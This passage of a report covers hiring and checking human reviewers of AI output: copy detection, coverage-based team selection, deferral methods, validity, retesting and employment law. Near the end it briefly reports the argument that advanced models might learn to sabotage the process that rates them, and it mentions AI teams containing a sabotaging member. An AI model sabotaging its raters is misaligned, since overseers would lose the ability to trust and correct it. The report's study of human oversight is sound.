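A right answer that matches the model's is weak evidence of copying, because honest candidates also give right answers. A matching wrong answer is stronger evidence if there were several other ways to be wrong. For example, a candidate who gives the same unusual wrong dates as the model on ten questions has probably used the model or the same faulty source.

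The employer first needs to know how often honest people make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose that when participants in a supervised pilot miss an item the model also gets wrong, they choose the model's answer half the time. An honest candidate who misses 30 such items should then match the model on about 15. If each item independently has a 50% chance of a match, 27 or more matches would occur about four times in a million. But 20 or more would occur about 5% of the time, so among 100 honest candidates who each miss 30 such items, about five would look this suspicious.

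If a question has only two options, a candidate who gets it wrong when the model did must have chosen the model's answer, so the match is no evidence that the candidate used the model. Shared errors are also weak evidence when one wrong answer is especially tempting. People tend to get the same questions wrong as a model even without its help, so honest candidates will share some of its errors. People who learned from the same textbook may also choose the same wrong answers.

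Errors in the answer key can make a very good candidate look like a cheat, because right answers that the candidate shares with the model are marked as shared mistakes. The employer should recheck the key on the items that raised suspicion before accusing anyone.

The absence of shared errors doesn't prove honesty either. A model may give a different wrong answer on another run, and a candidate can consult a model without copying its final answer. In one example from Shi and colleagues, three people used Gemini's subtasks to try to identify a Danish film director. Each relied on a different suggested fact and named a different wrong director.

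In a two-stage exam, only first answers can be evidence of secret copying, because candidates are allowed to use the advice afterwards. An unusual number of matches with the model's answers justifies a supervised retest but doesn't prove cheating. If the candidate's q0 and q1 are similar in the retest, the matches probably reflect how the candidate thinks. That may still be a reason not to hire them, since they would make many of the model's mistakes at work.

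### What candidates will study

Qiu and colleagues predict that competition leads weaker candidates, but not the strongest ones, to put too much effort into the mechanical part of a test. They examined nearly 1,500 pieces of code from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used about 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones, but a similar number of mechanical ones. The competitions predate ChatGPT, so the results support the claim that such tests work when AI is weak, but can't show whether the tests collapse, as predicted, when AI is strong.

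Candidates who know that an exam contains many model errors can prepare by running the model on practice cases and learning where it fails, which is useful because reviewers need that knowledge at work. Learning to recognise the style of planted errors won't help them at work if the model's real mistakes look different. Memorising leaked items won't help either, and it can give a candidate a high q0 without any skill at finding errors.

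Candidates who learn that the model is wrong on half the exam may also object to its answers far more often than they would at work. This would raise their q0 and lower their q1, and the employer could mistake a temporary change in strategy for a difference in skill. The employer can say that the exam's mix of items differs from the job's without giving the proportions, and should tell all candidates the same thing about how reliable the model is at work.

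Candidates need to know what the exam measures. The employer can explain that it scores the model errors they correct separately from the right answers they keep, describe the consequences of each kind of mistake, and provide practice items from the same sources as the exam. The employer should keep the live items private and draw new ones from recent model failures. Asking candidates to identify the error in some of the answers they reject makes it harder to raise their score by objecting at random.

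An exam can also test how candidates use AI. Qiu and colleagues cite a Google pilot in which candidates for software jobs fix faulty code with an AI assistant, and interviewers judge how well they instruct it and verify its solutions. Verifying solutions is close to a reviewer's job, but such an interview measures q0 only if the assistant makes mistakes. If it makes none for one candidate and five for another, their results aren't comparable. An employer can avoid this by giving every candidate the same recorded model outputs, including confirmed errors.

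## Selecting a group of reviewers who correct different errors

If all candidates answer the same model-wrong items, an employer can see how many errors each one corrects and which ones. This matters when hiring more than one reviewer, because two people with a high q0 may correct the same errors.

Suppose an exam has 100 cases that the model gets wrong. Candidate X corrects 50 of them. Candidate Y corrects 48, but 45 of those are among X's 50. Candidate Z corrects only 30, but 25 of those are cases that X gets wrong.

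| Pair | Both correct it | Only one corrects it | At least one corrects it (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| X and Z | 5 | 70 | 75 |

An employer who hires the two highest scorers, X and Y, is left with 47 errors that neither catches. Hiring X and Z would leave only 25, even though Z scored much lower than Y.

Y also corrects 90% of the errors that X corrects, and Z corrects 10% of them. Real pairs of reviewers probably fall between these extremes. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, when one person was right and the AI was wrong, a second person was also right 47% of the time.

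### Adding one reviewer at a time

A simple rule builds a group from the exam results:

1. Exclude candidates who do too badly on the items the model gets right.
2. Choose the candidate who corrects the most errors, and cross those errors off.
3. Add the candidate who corrects the most remaining errors, and cross those off too.
4. Repeat until the places are full or the next person would add too little to be worth their pay.

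In the example, the rule chooses X and then Z. Y could then add at most three errors.

The rule doesn't always find the best group. Suppose Q and R each correct 48 errors, with none in common, and P corrects 50, of which Q also corrects 25 and R the other 25. The rule picks P first, so a group of two covers 73 errors, while Q and R together would cover 96. With 20 candidates there are only 1,140 possible groups of three, so a computer can check them all.

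Either method favours lucky groups, because a correct guess looks the same as a real correction. On cases with two options, five people flipping coins would cover about 97% of the errors. The employer should therefore choose the group using some of the items and measure its coverage on the rest.

### Coverage needs a way to recognise the right answer

Unlike the exam, the job has no answer key, so someone or something has to decide between X and Z in the 70 of 100 cases where their verdicts differ. A coin flip would get half of those right. Adding the five cases that both correct gives a total of 40, which is worse than using X alone. To beat X, the employer needs a method that picks the right person in more than 45 of the 70 disagreements, or about 64%.

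On cases with two options, the employer could overturn the model's answer whenever either reviewer objects. This corrects every error that at least one of them catches, but it also overturns a right answer whenever either one wrongly objects. Suppose each reviewer has a q1 of 90%, and their wrong objections are unrelated. On 100 routed cases, 40 of which the model gets wrong, X and Z would correct 30 errors and overturn about 11 right answers, for a net gain of about 19. X alone would gain 14. X and Y would gain only about 10, because Y adds as many wrong objections as Z but hardly any new corrections.

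The employer should decide how the group will work before choosing its members. It should then compare the net gains, because coverage alone would favour a candidate who always opposes the model.

There are three common ways to use several reviewers, and each relies on something different to find the right answer.

| Method | Who reviews a case | When it finds the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Everyone, separately | Most reviewers have it |
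| Assignment | One person | Past results predict who will have it |
| Discussion | Everyone, together | Someone who has it can convince the others |

### Voting

Suppose X, Y and Z vote on the 100 cases the model got wrong, each with two options, and Z misses the three errors that Y corrects and X doesn't. At least one of them is right on 78 cases, but the majority is right only when at least two are, which happens on 45 to 50 cases. X and Y outvote Z on all 25 errors that only Z corrects, so the three-person vote is no better than X alone, who corrects 50.

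Voting helps when most people are right and their mistakes differ. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, voting raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% over the full set of sentences, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and ties counted as "inaccurate". If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and their errors were unrelated, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was less than half as large, evidently because the raters made many of the same mistakes.

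A group chosen because its members make different errors could therefore gain more from voting, but only on cases where the members are usually right. In the study by Xu and colleagues, individuals answered the questions about sabotage correctly less than half the time, and the majority vote did slightly worse than a single person.

### Sending each case to the person likeliest to be right

If Z's 25 extra corrections are mostly of one type, such as misread tables, the employer can send cases with tables to Z and the rest to X. Each case then needs only one review, so other reviewers can't outvote Z.

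Machine-learning researchers try to learn such assignments from data, which they call learning to defer to multiple experts. Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, train two systems together. A classifier can answer cases itself, and an allocation system gives every person and the classifier a weight for each case. The weights add up to one, and they determine how likely the team is to give a particular answer:

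team's probability of an answer = total weight of the people who gave it + classifier's weight × classifier's probability for it

Suppose Z is right about a training case and X is wrong. The allocation system gives Z a weight of 0.6, X a weight of 0.3 and the classifier a weight of 0.1, and the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 20%. The team's probability of being right is then 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 62%. Training adjusts both the allocation system and the classifier to raise this probability. The allocation system shifts weight to Z on similar cases, and the classifier improves most on cases that the people get wrong. After training, whichever of the three has the largest weight on a case answers it alone.

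The method works well when people's strengths clearly differ. In one experiment, Hemmer and colleagues simulated two experts who each identified 90 of 100 kinds of image perfectly and guessed on the rest. The team's accuracy rose as the experts' knowledge overlapped less, even though neither expert became more accurate.

With real radiologists, the gains were small. The table shows the percentage of chest X-rays on which each of four pairs correctly judged whether part of the lung looked abnormally opaque.

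| Pair | Better radiologist alone | Assignment between the two | Assignment among the two and the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34 | 95.34 | 95.45 |
| 2 | 91.01 | 91.08 | 91.72 |
| 3 | 88.84 | 88.33 | 90.36 |
| 4 | 91.31 | 91.29 | 91.51 |

Adding the classifier raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 points over the better radiologist. Assigning X-rays between the two radiologists gained essentially nothing. Results from the first pair suggest this was because the system could find no area where the weaker radiologist was clearly better. On the X-rays that the full system sent to the weaker radiologist, that radiologist was right 98.8% of the time and the stronger one would have been right 98.6% of the time.

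These results show that an employer shouldn't expect two qualified people to complement each other without evidence from their own answers. They cover only four pairs and one kind of finding, so they don't rule out that varied groups can help.

That evidence is hard to collect because the method needs every person's answer to every training case. The X-ray collection had 4,374 images and 22 radiologists, but only three radiologists had read each image. Hemmer and colleagues could therefore test only pairs of radiologists who had read more than 800 of the same images, and no third radiologist had read enough of those images to be added. A screening exam is far too short for this method. If 60 items that the model gets wrong are divided among three types, each person's accuracy on a type has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the employer could act only on large differences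 between people.

An earlier method, from *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021), outperformed its baselines on content-moderation labels from online workers. When Hemmer and colleagues tried it on the radiologists, it did worse than the better radiologist in each of the four pairs. Later work has tried to reduce the data needed and improve the theory. *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (2023) covers experts who have answered only some of the training cases. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a 2023 study of mathematical guarantees for choosing the right expert, and a 2025 method by Paat and Shen that picks several relevant experts for each case instead of one.

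Assigning cases can also overload the best people. Hemmer and colleagues put no limit on how many cases one person receives, so an employer would need a backup for when that person is busy. They also note that their method could reveal how much each person contributes. An employer could use this information to decide whom to drop or what training people need.

### Discussion

Choosing one person's answer wastes information when each person knows only part of what the case requires. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) gives an example with a model and a human expert that applies equally well to two people. A case has four equally likely answers, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which is right. One person knows the first fact and the other knows the second, so each can rule out two answers but must guess between the other two, and is right half the time. A rule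 that chooses between their answers without knowing more can't do better. If they share their facts, they are always right. A group can therefore sometimes correct errors that none of its members would correct alone, and a coverage score can't detect this.

But discussion can make a group abandon a right answer that one member already had. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four AI models that discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. They fell short even when the researchers told them who the expert was, because the models tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views. Larger teams did worse. The tendency to compromise did, however, make teams resistant to a member trying to sabotage them.

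People may behave differently. According to psychological research cited by Pappu and colleagues, human teams reliably match their best member when they know who that is and the answer can be shown to be correct. When they don't know who it is, they usually do better than their average member but not as well as their best. A reviewer who finds a wrong sum can show it to the others, but one who senses that a plan is deceptive may not persuade them. In the experiment by Baig and colleagues, discussion in pairs didn't make AI safety researchers agree more about which research proposals were better.

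An employer who wants to use discussion should have reviewers record their own answers first. Comparing these with the final answers shows whether the group tends to adopt right answers that only some reviewers gave or to talk those reviewers out of them. If it mostly talks them out of right answers, assignment is cheaper and probably better.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) make the best-known argument for choosing a varied group in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They found that a team picked at random from a varied pool of capable problem solvers could beat a team of the best individuals, because the best tend to think alike.

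Their main evidence is a computer simulation, which *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated. Each problem is a ring of 2,000 points with random heights from 1 to 100, and higher points are better answers. A problem solver has three step sizes, each from 1 to 12. It tries them in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher point, and stops when none does. The next member of the group then continues from there. Over 1,000 rings, groups of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best, and the random group did better 97.6% of the time. The best solvers had similar step sizes. On one ring, all nine used both 4 and 12, so they got stuck in the same places.

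Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She gave a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Adding the assumption that no two answers are equally good fixes it, but she considers the result trivial. The theorem assumes that everyone in the pool working together always finds the best answer, and that no individual always does. The proof compares a group big enough to include everyone with a group made entirely of copies of the best individual. With six problem solvers, for example, both groups might have 50 members. Employers can't hire 50 copies of one applicant, so Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

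She also argued that the simulation shows the value of randomness. When she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

Defenders have answered both objections. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though it values her discussion of randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) contends that her argument fails and that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Under Hong and Page's measure, a solver with steps 1, 2 and 3 is completely different from one with steps 3, 1 and 2, although both have the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead built groups with as many different steps as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups. This result is the closest support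 in this debate for choosing reviewers by coverage.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects Page's reply to Thompson and derives an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from revised assumptions.

The most useful objection for an employer is that success on one of Hong and Page's random rings barely predicts success on the next, so the "best" solvers are mostly lucky and an exam would be pointless. Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points more similar in height, so that success on one ring did predict success on another. Once the rings were smooth enough, the nine best solvers narrowly beat nine random ones. Random groups did better again when solvers could draw on a wider range of steps, or when the groups were larger. Selecting by ability worked better for smaller groups, and groups that combined the best solvers with random ones often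 did better than either kind.

In simulated choices between two options, *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* also found some conditions where diverse groups do better and others where groups of higher-ability members do better. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, however, concludes that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when diversity matters more than ability.

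The simulation also removes the main difficulty in using a varied group of reviewers, which is recognising the better answer. Its problem solvers can see the height of every point they try, so the group always keeps a better answer when someone finds one. Some review work can be checked just as directly. If a reviewer claims that a program fails on a certain input, someone can run it on that input, and if they claim that a source doesn't contain a quotation, someone can search the source. For such work, coverage is a good guide and Z is a better second hire than Y. For judgements that nobody can check, the employer should choose mainly on individual q0 and q1, and use overlap to decide between candidates with similar scores.

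In this debate, "diversity" means differences in how people approach problems. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, a news release about Hong and Page's research, says that it doesn't necessarily mean differences in race, gender, age or life experience. An employer can't identify it from a CV either, because two candidates from different professions may miss the same errors and two from the same department may miss different ones. The employer has to compare the candidates' answers item by item.

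## Checking the exam against later work and renewing it

An exam score is a prediction of how well someone will review cases later. Psychologists use the term "predictive validity" for the strength of the link between scores and later performance, and they usually express it as a correlation. To measure it, an employer needs a record of what reviewers got right at work, and has to plan that record before the first reviewer starts.

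### Recording corrections and spoiled answers

In the earlier example, reviewer B corrected 44 errors among 200 routed cases and overturned 18 right answers, a net gain of 26. If each case has two options, experts can measure this gain by checking only the 62 cases where B disagreed with the model, because B left the model's answer unchanged in the rest.

But q0 also depends on the errors B accepted, which are all among the other 138 cases. If the experts check a random 46 of these and find 12 model errors, the 138 cases probably contain about 36. B's q0 would then be about 44 out of 80, or 55%, though with a sample this small it could easily be 50% or 60%. An employer who checks only disagreements can tell whether a reviewer is useful but can't compare the result with an exam's q0.

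The sample has to be random. Checking only cases with warning signs, as Amoei and colleagues recommend for hospitals, should find more errors per hour, but the resulting q0 would apply only to cases with those signs.

One expert's check may also be wrong. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared AI models' work with professionals' work on realistic office tasks. They took tasks on which an expert had preferred the professional's work to that of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work. In about 23% of these ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better. On work like this, an employer who relies on one checker will wrongly record some of a reviewer's decisions as corrections and others as mistakes.

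The same experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic and about 26% as bad, and most often called the work acceptable but weaker. Recording the severity of each missed error this way lets the employer weight errors as it did when scoring the exam.

### Inserting cases with known answers

Checking real cases is slow, and each reviewer sees different ones, so the employer can also mix in cases whose answers experts have already confirmed. Suppose a reviewer handles 50 cases a day, including two inserted ones, and the model got one of those two wrong. After three months, the employer has the reviewer's results on about 60 cases the model got wrong. That gives q0 a standard error of about 6 points, the same as an exam with 60 such cases.

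Inserted cases only work if they look like the rest, because reviewers who recognise an old date, a repeated case or the style of a planted error may take more care than usual. The employer should tell reviewers that such cases exist without identifying them, and make sure that none of them leads to a real decision.

### Why the correlation among those hired is too low

Suppose the employer hires the top 20 of 100 candidates and later finds a correlation of only 0.33 between their exam scores and their q0 at work. The exam looks weak because the comparison includes only people who did well on it. Their scores differ little, so luck and everything the exam didn't measure account for most of the differences in their work. Statisticians call this range restriction.

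The usual correction needs the spread of exam scores among all candidates and among those hired. If *r* is the correlation among those hired and *u* is the first standard deviation divided by the second:

corrected correlation = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

In the earlier example, the q0 scores of all candidates had a standard deviation of 13.6 points. The standard deviation among the top 20 would be about 6.4, so *u* is about 2.1. The corrected correlation is 0.70 ÷ 1.18, or about 0.60, so the exam predicts q0 much better among all candidates than it seemed to among the top 20.

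The correction assumes that the link between exam and work is equally strong at all scores and that the employer chose people by exam score alone. If interviews also played a part, the corrected figure can be quite wrong. The correction can't make up for a small sample either. With 20 people, an observed correlation of 0.33 is compatible with anything from about −0.13 to 0.67, which becomes −0.27 to 0.89 after correction. With 200 people, the corrected range would be about 0.40 to 0.73.

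Chance also affects the measurement of the work. If the employer measures q0 on 40 cases for each of the 20 hired reviewers, chance variation in the results is about as large as the real differences between the reviewers. Even their true skill would then correlate with the results at only about 0.7.

### Hiring a few people below the cut-off

An employer can avoid most of this problem by hiring the top 15 candidates and choosing the other five at random from the remaining 85. The spread of scores among the 20 is then almost as wide as among all the candidates. If the true correlation is 0.60, the employer should observe about 0.59 without any correction, and 20 people are usually enough to show that the exam has some predictive value.

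If q0 results at work have a standard deviation of about 14 points, the five would correct about 10 fewer of every 100 model errors than the five they replaced. The employer can limit the harm by having a second person check their work and keeping them off the highest-stakes cases. A cheaper method is to pay a random sample of rejected candidates to spend a day reviewing old cases with confirmed answers. Either method can also show that the cut-off is too high, which no study of successful candidates can do.

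### Comparing the exam with cheaper methods

The table shows each method's estimated gain over random hiring, in percentage points, when an employer hires the top 20 of 100 candidates. The estimates use the earlier figures for the model's accuracy (85% on ordinary cases, 60% on routed ones) and for the spread of candidates' skills, and they assume q0 and q1 are unrelated.

| Method | Gain in q0 | Gain in q1 | Gain in accuracy on routed cases |
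|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials that don't predict either skill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary exam, 120 items | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Exam with 63 model-wrong and 57 model-right items | 13.0 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Paid trial on 200 routed cases, all confirmed | 13.0 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

The special exam more than doubles the ordinary exam's gain in q0, but it raises accuracy on routed cases by only 1.4 points more, or 14 more right answers per 1,000 cases. If q0 and q1 have a correlation of 0.5, that advantage falls to about eight per 1,000 cases. An employer may reasonably use the ordinary exam if it has few cases and mistakes do little harm. However, if a missed error counts twice as much as an overturned right answer, the special exam reduces loss by about 12 units per 100 cases, compared with about 7.6 for the ordinary exam.

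The first row is a worst case for credentials, which can still rule out people who lack the basic knowledge for the work. But among qualified radiologists, Yu and colleagues found that experience and subspecialty didn't reliably predict how AI help affected performance. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges of AI output from experts' reasoning, combines a check of people's backgrounds with a test. It favours people whose work exposes their conclusions to challenge, then gives every candidate exercises on cases it has already scored and on ambiguous ones. It assesses how thoroughly they reason rather than whether their answers match its own. This may be a good way to find careful people, but it doesn't measure whether they are right where a particular model is wrong.

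The trial probably outperforms the exam by more than the table suggests, because the table assumes that the exam and the work require exactly the same skills. A trial also includes fatigue, time pressure and the real software. But it is too expensive to run for all 100 candidates, so it makes most sense for those who have passed the exam.

### Promoting the best writers to reviewers

GDPval chose its reviewers by general quality. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks. They needed at least four years of experience and a strong CV, and had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. GDPval selected fewer than 10% of applicants to contribute tasks.

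At first, the researchers reviewed every task themselves. They identified the experts who consistently wrote good tasks, trained them and made them reviewers. The most skilled reviewers became lead reviewers, who found and mentored others. The researchers kept checking samples of the tasks that reviewers approved.

Writing a good task and spotting flaws in someone else's are related skills, but the best writer may not be the best reviewer. The later checks were a sensible safeguard because they could reveal a good writer who approved bad tasks. The reviewers were checking people's work, however, so their record provides little evidence about q0 with any model.

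An exam would have been expensive here, because experts took 109 minutes on average to assess one piece of a model's work, at a cost of about $86. A 120-item exam would take 218 hours and cost over $10,000 per candidate. The fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues rated about 14 sentences an hour, so an exam of 120 sentences would take them less than nine hours. When each case takes hours, an employer has to learn about reviewers mostly from their work on the job, perhaps after a short test with a few known errors.

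### When a new model makes the items easy

A new model can quickly make an exam out of date, as happened with Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* then reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, QbitAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, a figure that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

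The first and last scores come from different versions of the set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026, which left 43. Two of these are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% is 40 of the other 41. Part of the rise therefore comes from repairing flawed problems. Even so, if an employer had collected problems that the best model failed in July 2025, the best model 14 months later would have solved almost all of them.

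Other work may change more slowly, since AI developers often target mathematics problems with checkable answers. Average accuracy also doesn't fully capture what changes. Amoei and colleagues call it "complementarity drift" when a model improves overall but its remaining errors shift to cases that people also get wrong. Reviewers then become less useful even though their own performance hasn't declined.

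An employer that has stored every candidate's answer to every item can recalculate q0 for a new model without giving a new exam. Suppose the new model fails on 20 of the 63 items the old model got wrong and on four of the 57 it got right. The employer would then calculate each candidate's q0 from those 24 items, though the standard error would rise to about 10 points. Most of the 24 are in the exam because the old model failed on them, so they may not be typical of the new model's errors, and the employer will soon need new cases.

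### When items leak

Items also lose value once candidates have seen them. Goldfarb and colleagues face a similar problem when they test AI models. Each round, they aim to refresh some of their test items and keep 65% the same so that they can compare results over time. They keep the items private because developers could otherwise train models to do well on those questions.

An employer can use the same split to check whether exam items have leaked. If earlier candidates got 45% of the items in each group right, and this year's candidates get 60% of the old items right but only 46% of the new ones, some of this year's candidates have probably seen the old items.

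Epoch made this kind of comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems scored at the time. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. A leak would have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI had access to, and the difference could have been due to chance.

### When reviewers improve

Practice can also make old scores misleading. After the experiments described earlier, Jain and colleagues ran another wave with raters from the same pool, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. On the routed sentences, they were right on 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the second wave. The model was right on 60.5% of the routed sentences, so the raters' lead over it doubled from 6.8 to 13.6 points.

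Meanwhile, the model's search results and selected evidence, the only kind of help that had clearly raised accuracy before, no longer made a clear difference. The fullest kind of help, which added the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Between these two waves, Jain and colleagues opened the version with evidence to everyone who had taken part before. The majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, and combining it with the model's answers on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, the highest in the study. Jain and colleagues note that practice may explain part of this result too.

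Practice may not explain all of the improvement. People could take part more than once, and those who came back may have been more motivated or better from the start. Some raters had also done fact-checking tasks for other teams. The figures are averages, so they can't show whether the raters who were best at first stayed ahead.

An employer should still expect a newly hired reviewer's q0 to change. A candidate just below the cut-off might pass after a few weeks of practice, and help that new reviewers need may harm their work once they have experience. The employer should therefore compare assisted and unassisted work again, using experienced reviewers, rather than relying on applicants' results.

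### When to retest

A fixed date is a poor trigger by itself, because a new model can arrive the week after a retest. A reasonable schedule combines regular checks with events:

| Trigger | What the employer should do |
|---|---|
| Every three months | Compare each reviewer's q0 and q1 on inserted cases with earlier results |
| Every year | Refresh about a third of the items and retest all reviewers |
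| New model, prompt or search tool | Run it on every item and recalculate q0 from stored answers; retest if fewer than about 30 model-wrong items remain |
| New routing rule | Reweight the scores, and test on any kind of case that reviewers have not seen before |
| New display of the model's answer | Repeat the assisted part of the exam |
| Signs of a leak | Replace the old items and retest the people affected under supervision |
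| A reviewer's q0 falls by more than 13 points | Check the answer key, then retest |

The 13 points in the last row are about twice the standard error of a q0 estimated from 60 cases. Even if nobody's skill changes, about one in 50 reviewers will score that far below their true level by chance each quarter, so the employer should retest such people before drawing conclusions.

Amoei and colleagues propose that named people in hospitals should be able to pause an AI tool and must order a new audit after any material version change. They acknowledge that this will be hardest where suppliers update their models often. A buyer can ask the supplier for advance notice of updates and for time to run the new version on the exam items.

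### When people no longer add accuracy

Reviewers no longer improve accuracy on routed cases when they overturn as many right answers as they correct errors. Suppose reviewers correct 100 errors and overturn 95 right answers over 1,000 routed cases with a new model. The net gain is five cases, with a standard error of about 14, so the true gain is unlikely to exceed about 33 cases, or 3 in 100. If reviewing 100 cases costs as much as ten errors, as in the earlier example, the reviewers are no longer worth their cost.

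The employer should first look for a narrower group of cases, such as those with the lowest confidence, on which people still do better than the model. It should also weight the counts by severity. If neither changes the result, recruiting better candidates might, but only if the employer can still use the exam to find people whose q0 and q1 are high enough to beat the model on these cases.

An organisation may have to keep human reviewers even then. Jain and colleagues argue that people will need to monitor advanced models because the models might learn to sabotage the process that rates them. The law may also require human oversight.

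### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to recognise over-reliance on the output and to override it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article prescribes an exam or a pass mark.

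A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, 2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Because employment is on the list, an employer that uses AI to score its screening exam may have to meet the same duties for that system.

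A training certificate is weak evidence of competence. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of training in AI literacy. A reviewer's q0 and q1, measured with the model's advice on screen, would be much stronger evidence.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law on employment tests. If a test disproportionately excludes members of a protected group, such as a race or sex, the employer may have to show that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) quotes this standard and notes that private plaintiffs can still sue under it.

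The federal government is withdrawing its guidance on how to meet the standard. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have set out how employers should validate a test since 1978. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. On 16 October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission submitted for review a rule that would rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The Commission projected in its agenda that the rule would take effect in January 2027. Employers could still be liable under Title VII if the guidelines were rescinded.

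Employers therefore still have good reason to keep evidence linking exam items to the cases reviewers actually handle, and exam scores to their later work. The comparison with cheaper methods may also matter in court. Under the Justice Department's reading, a plaintiff would have to identify an equally effective alternative that excludes fewer people from the affected group. An ordinary exam could be that alternative if it predicted the work just as well and excluded fewer people from that group.
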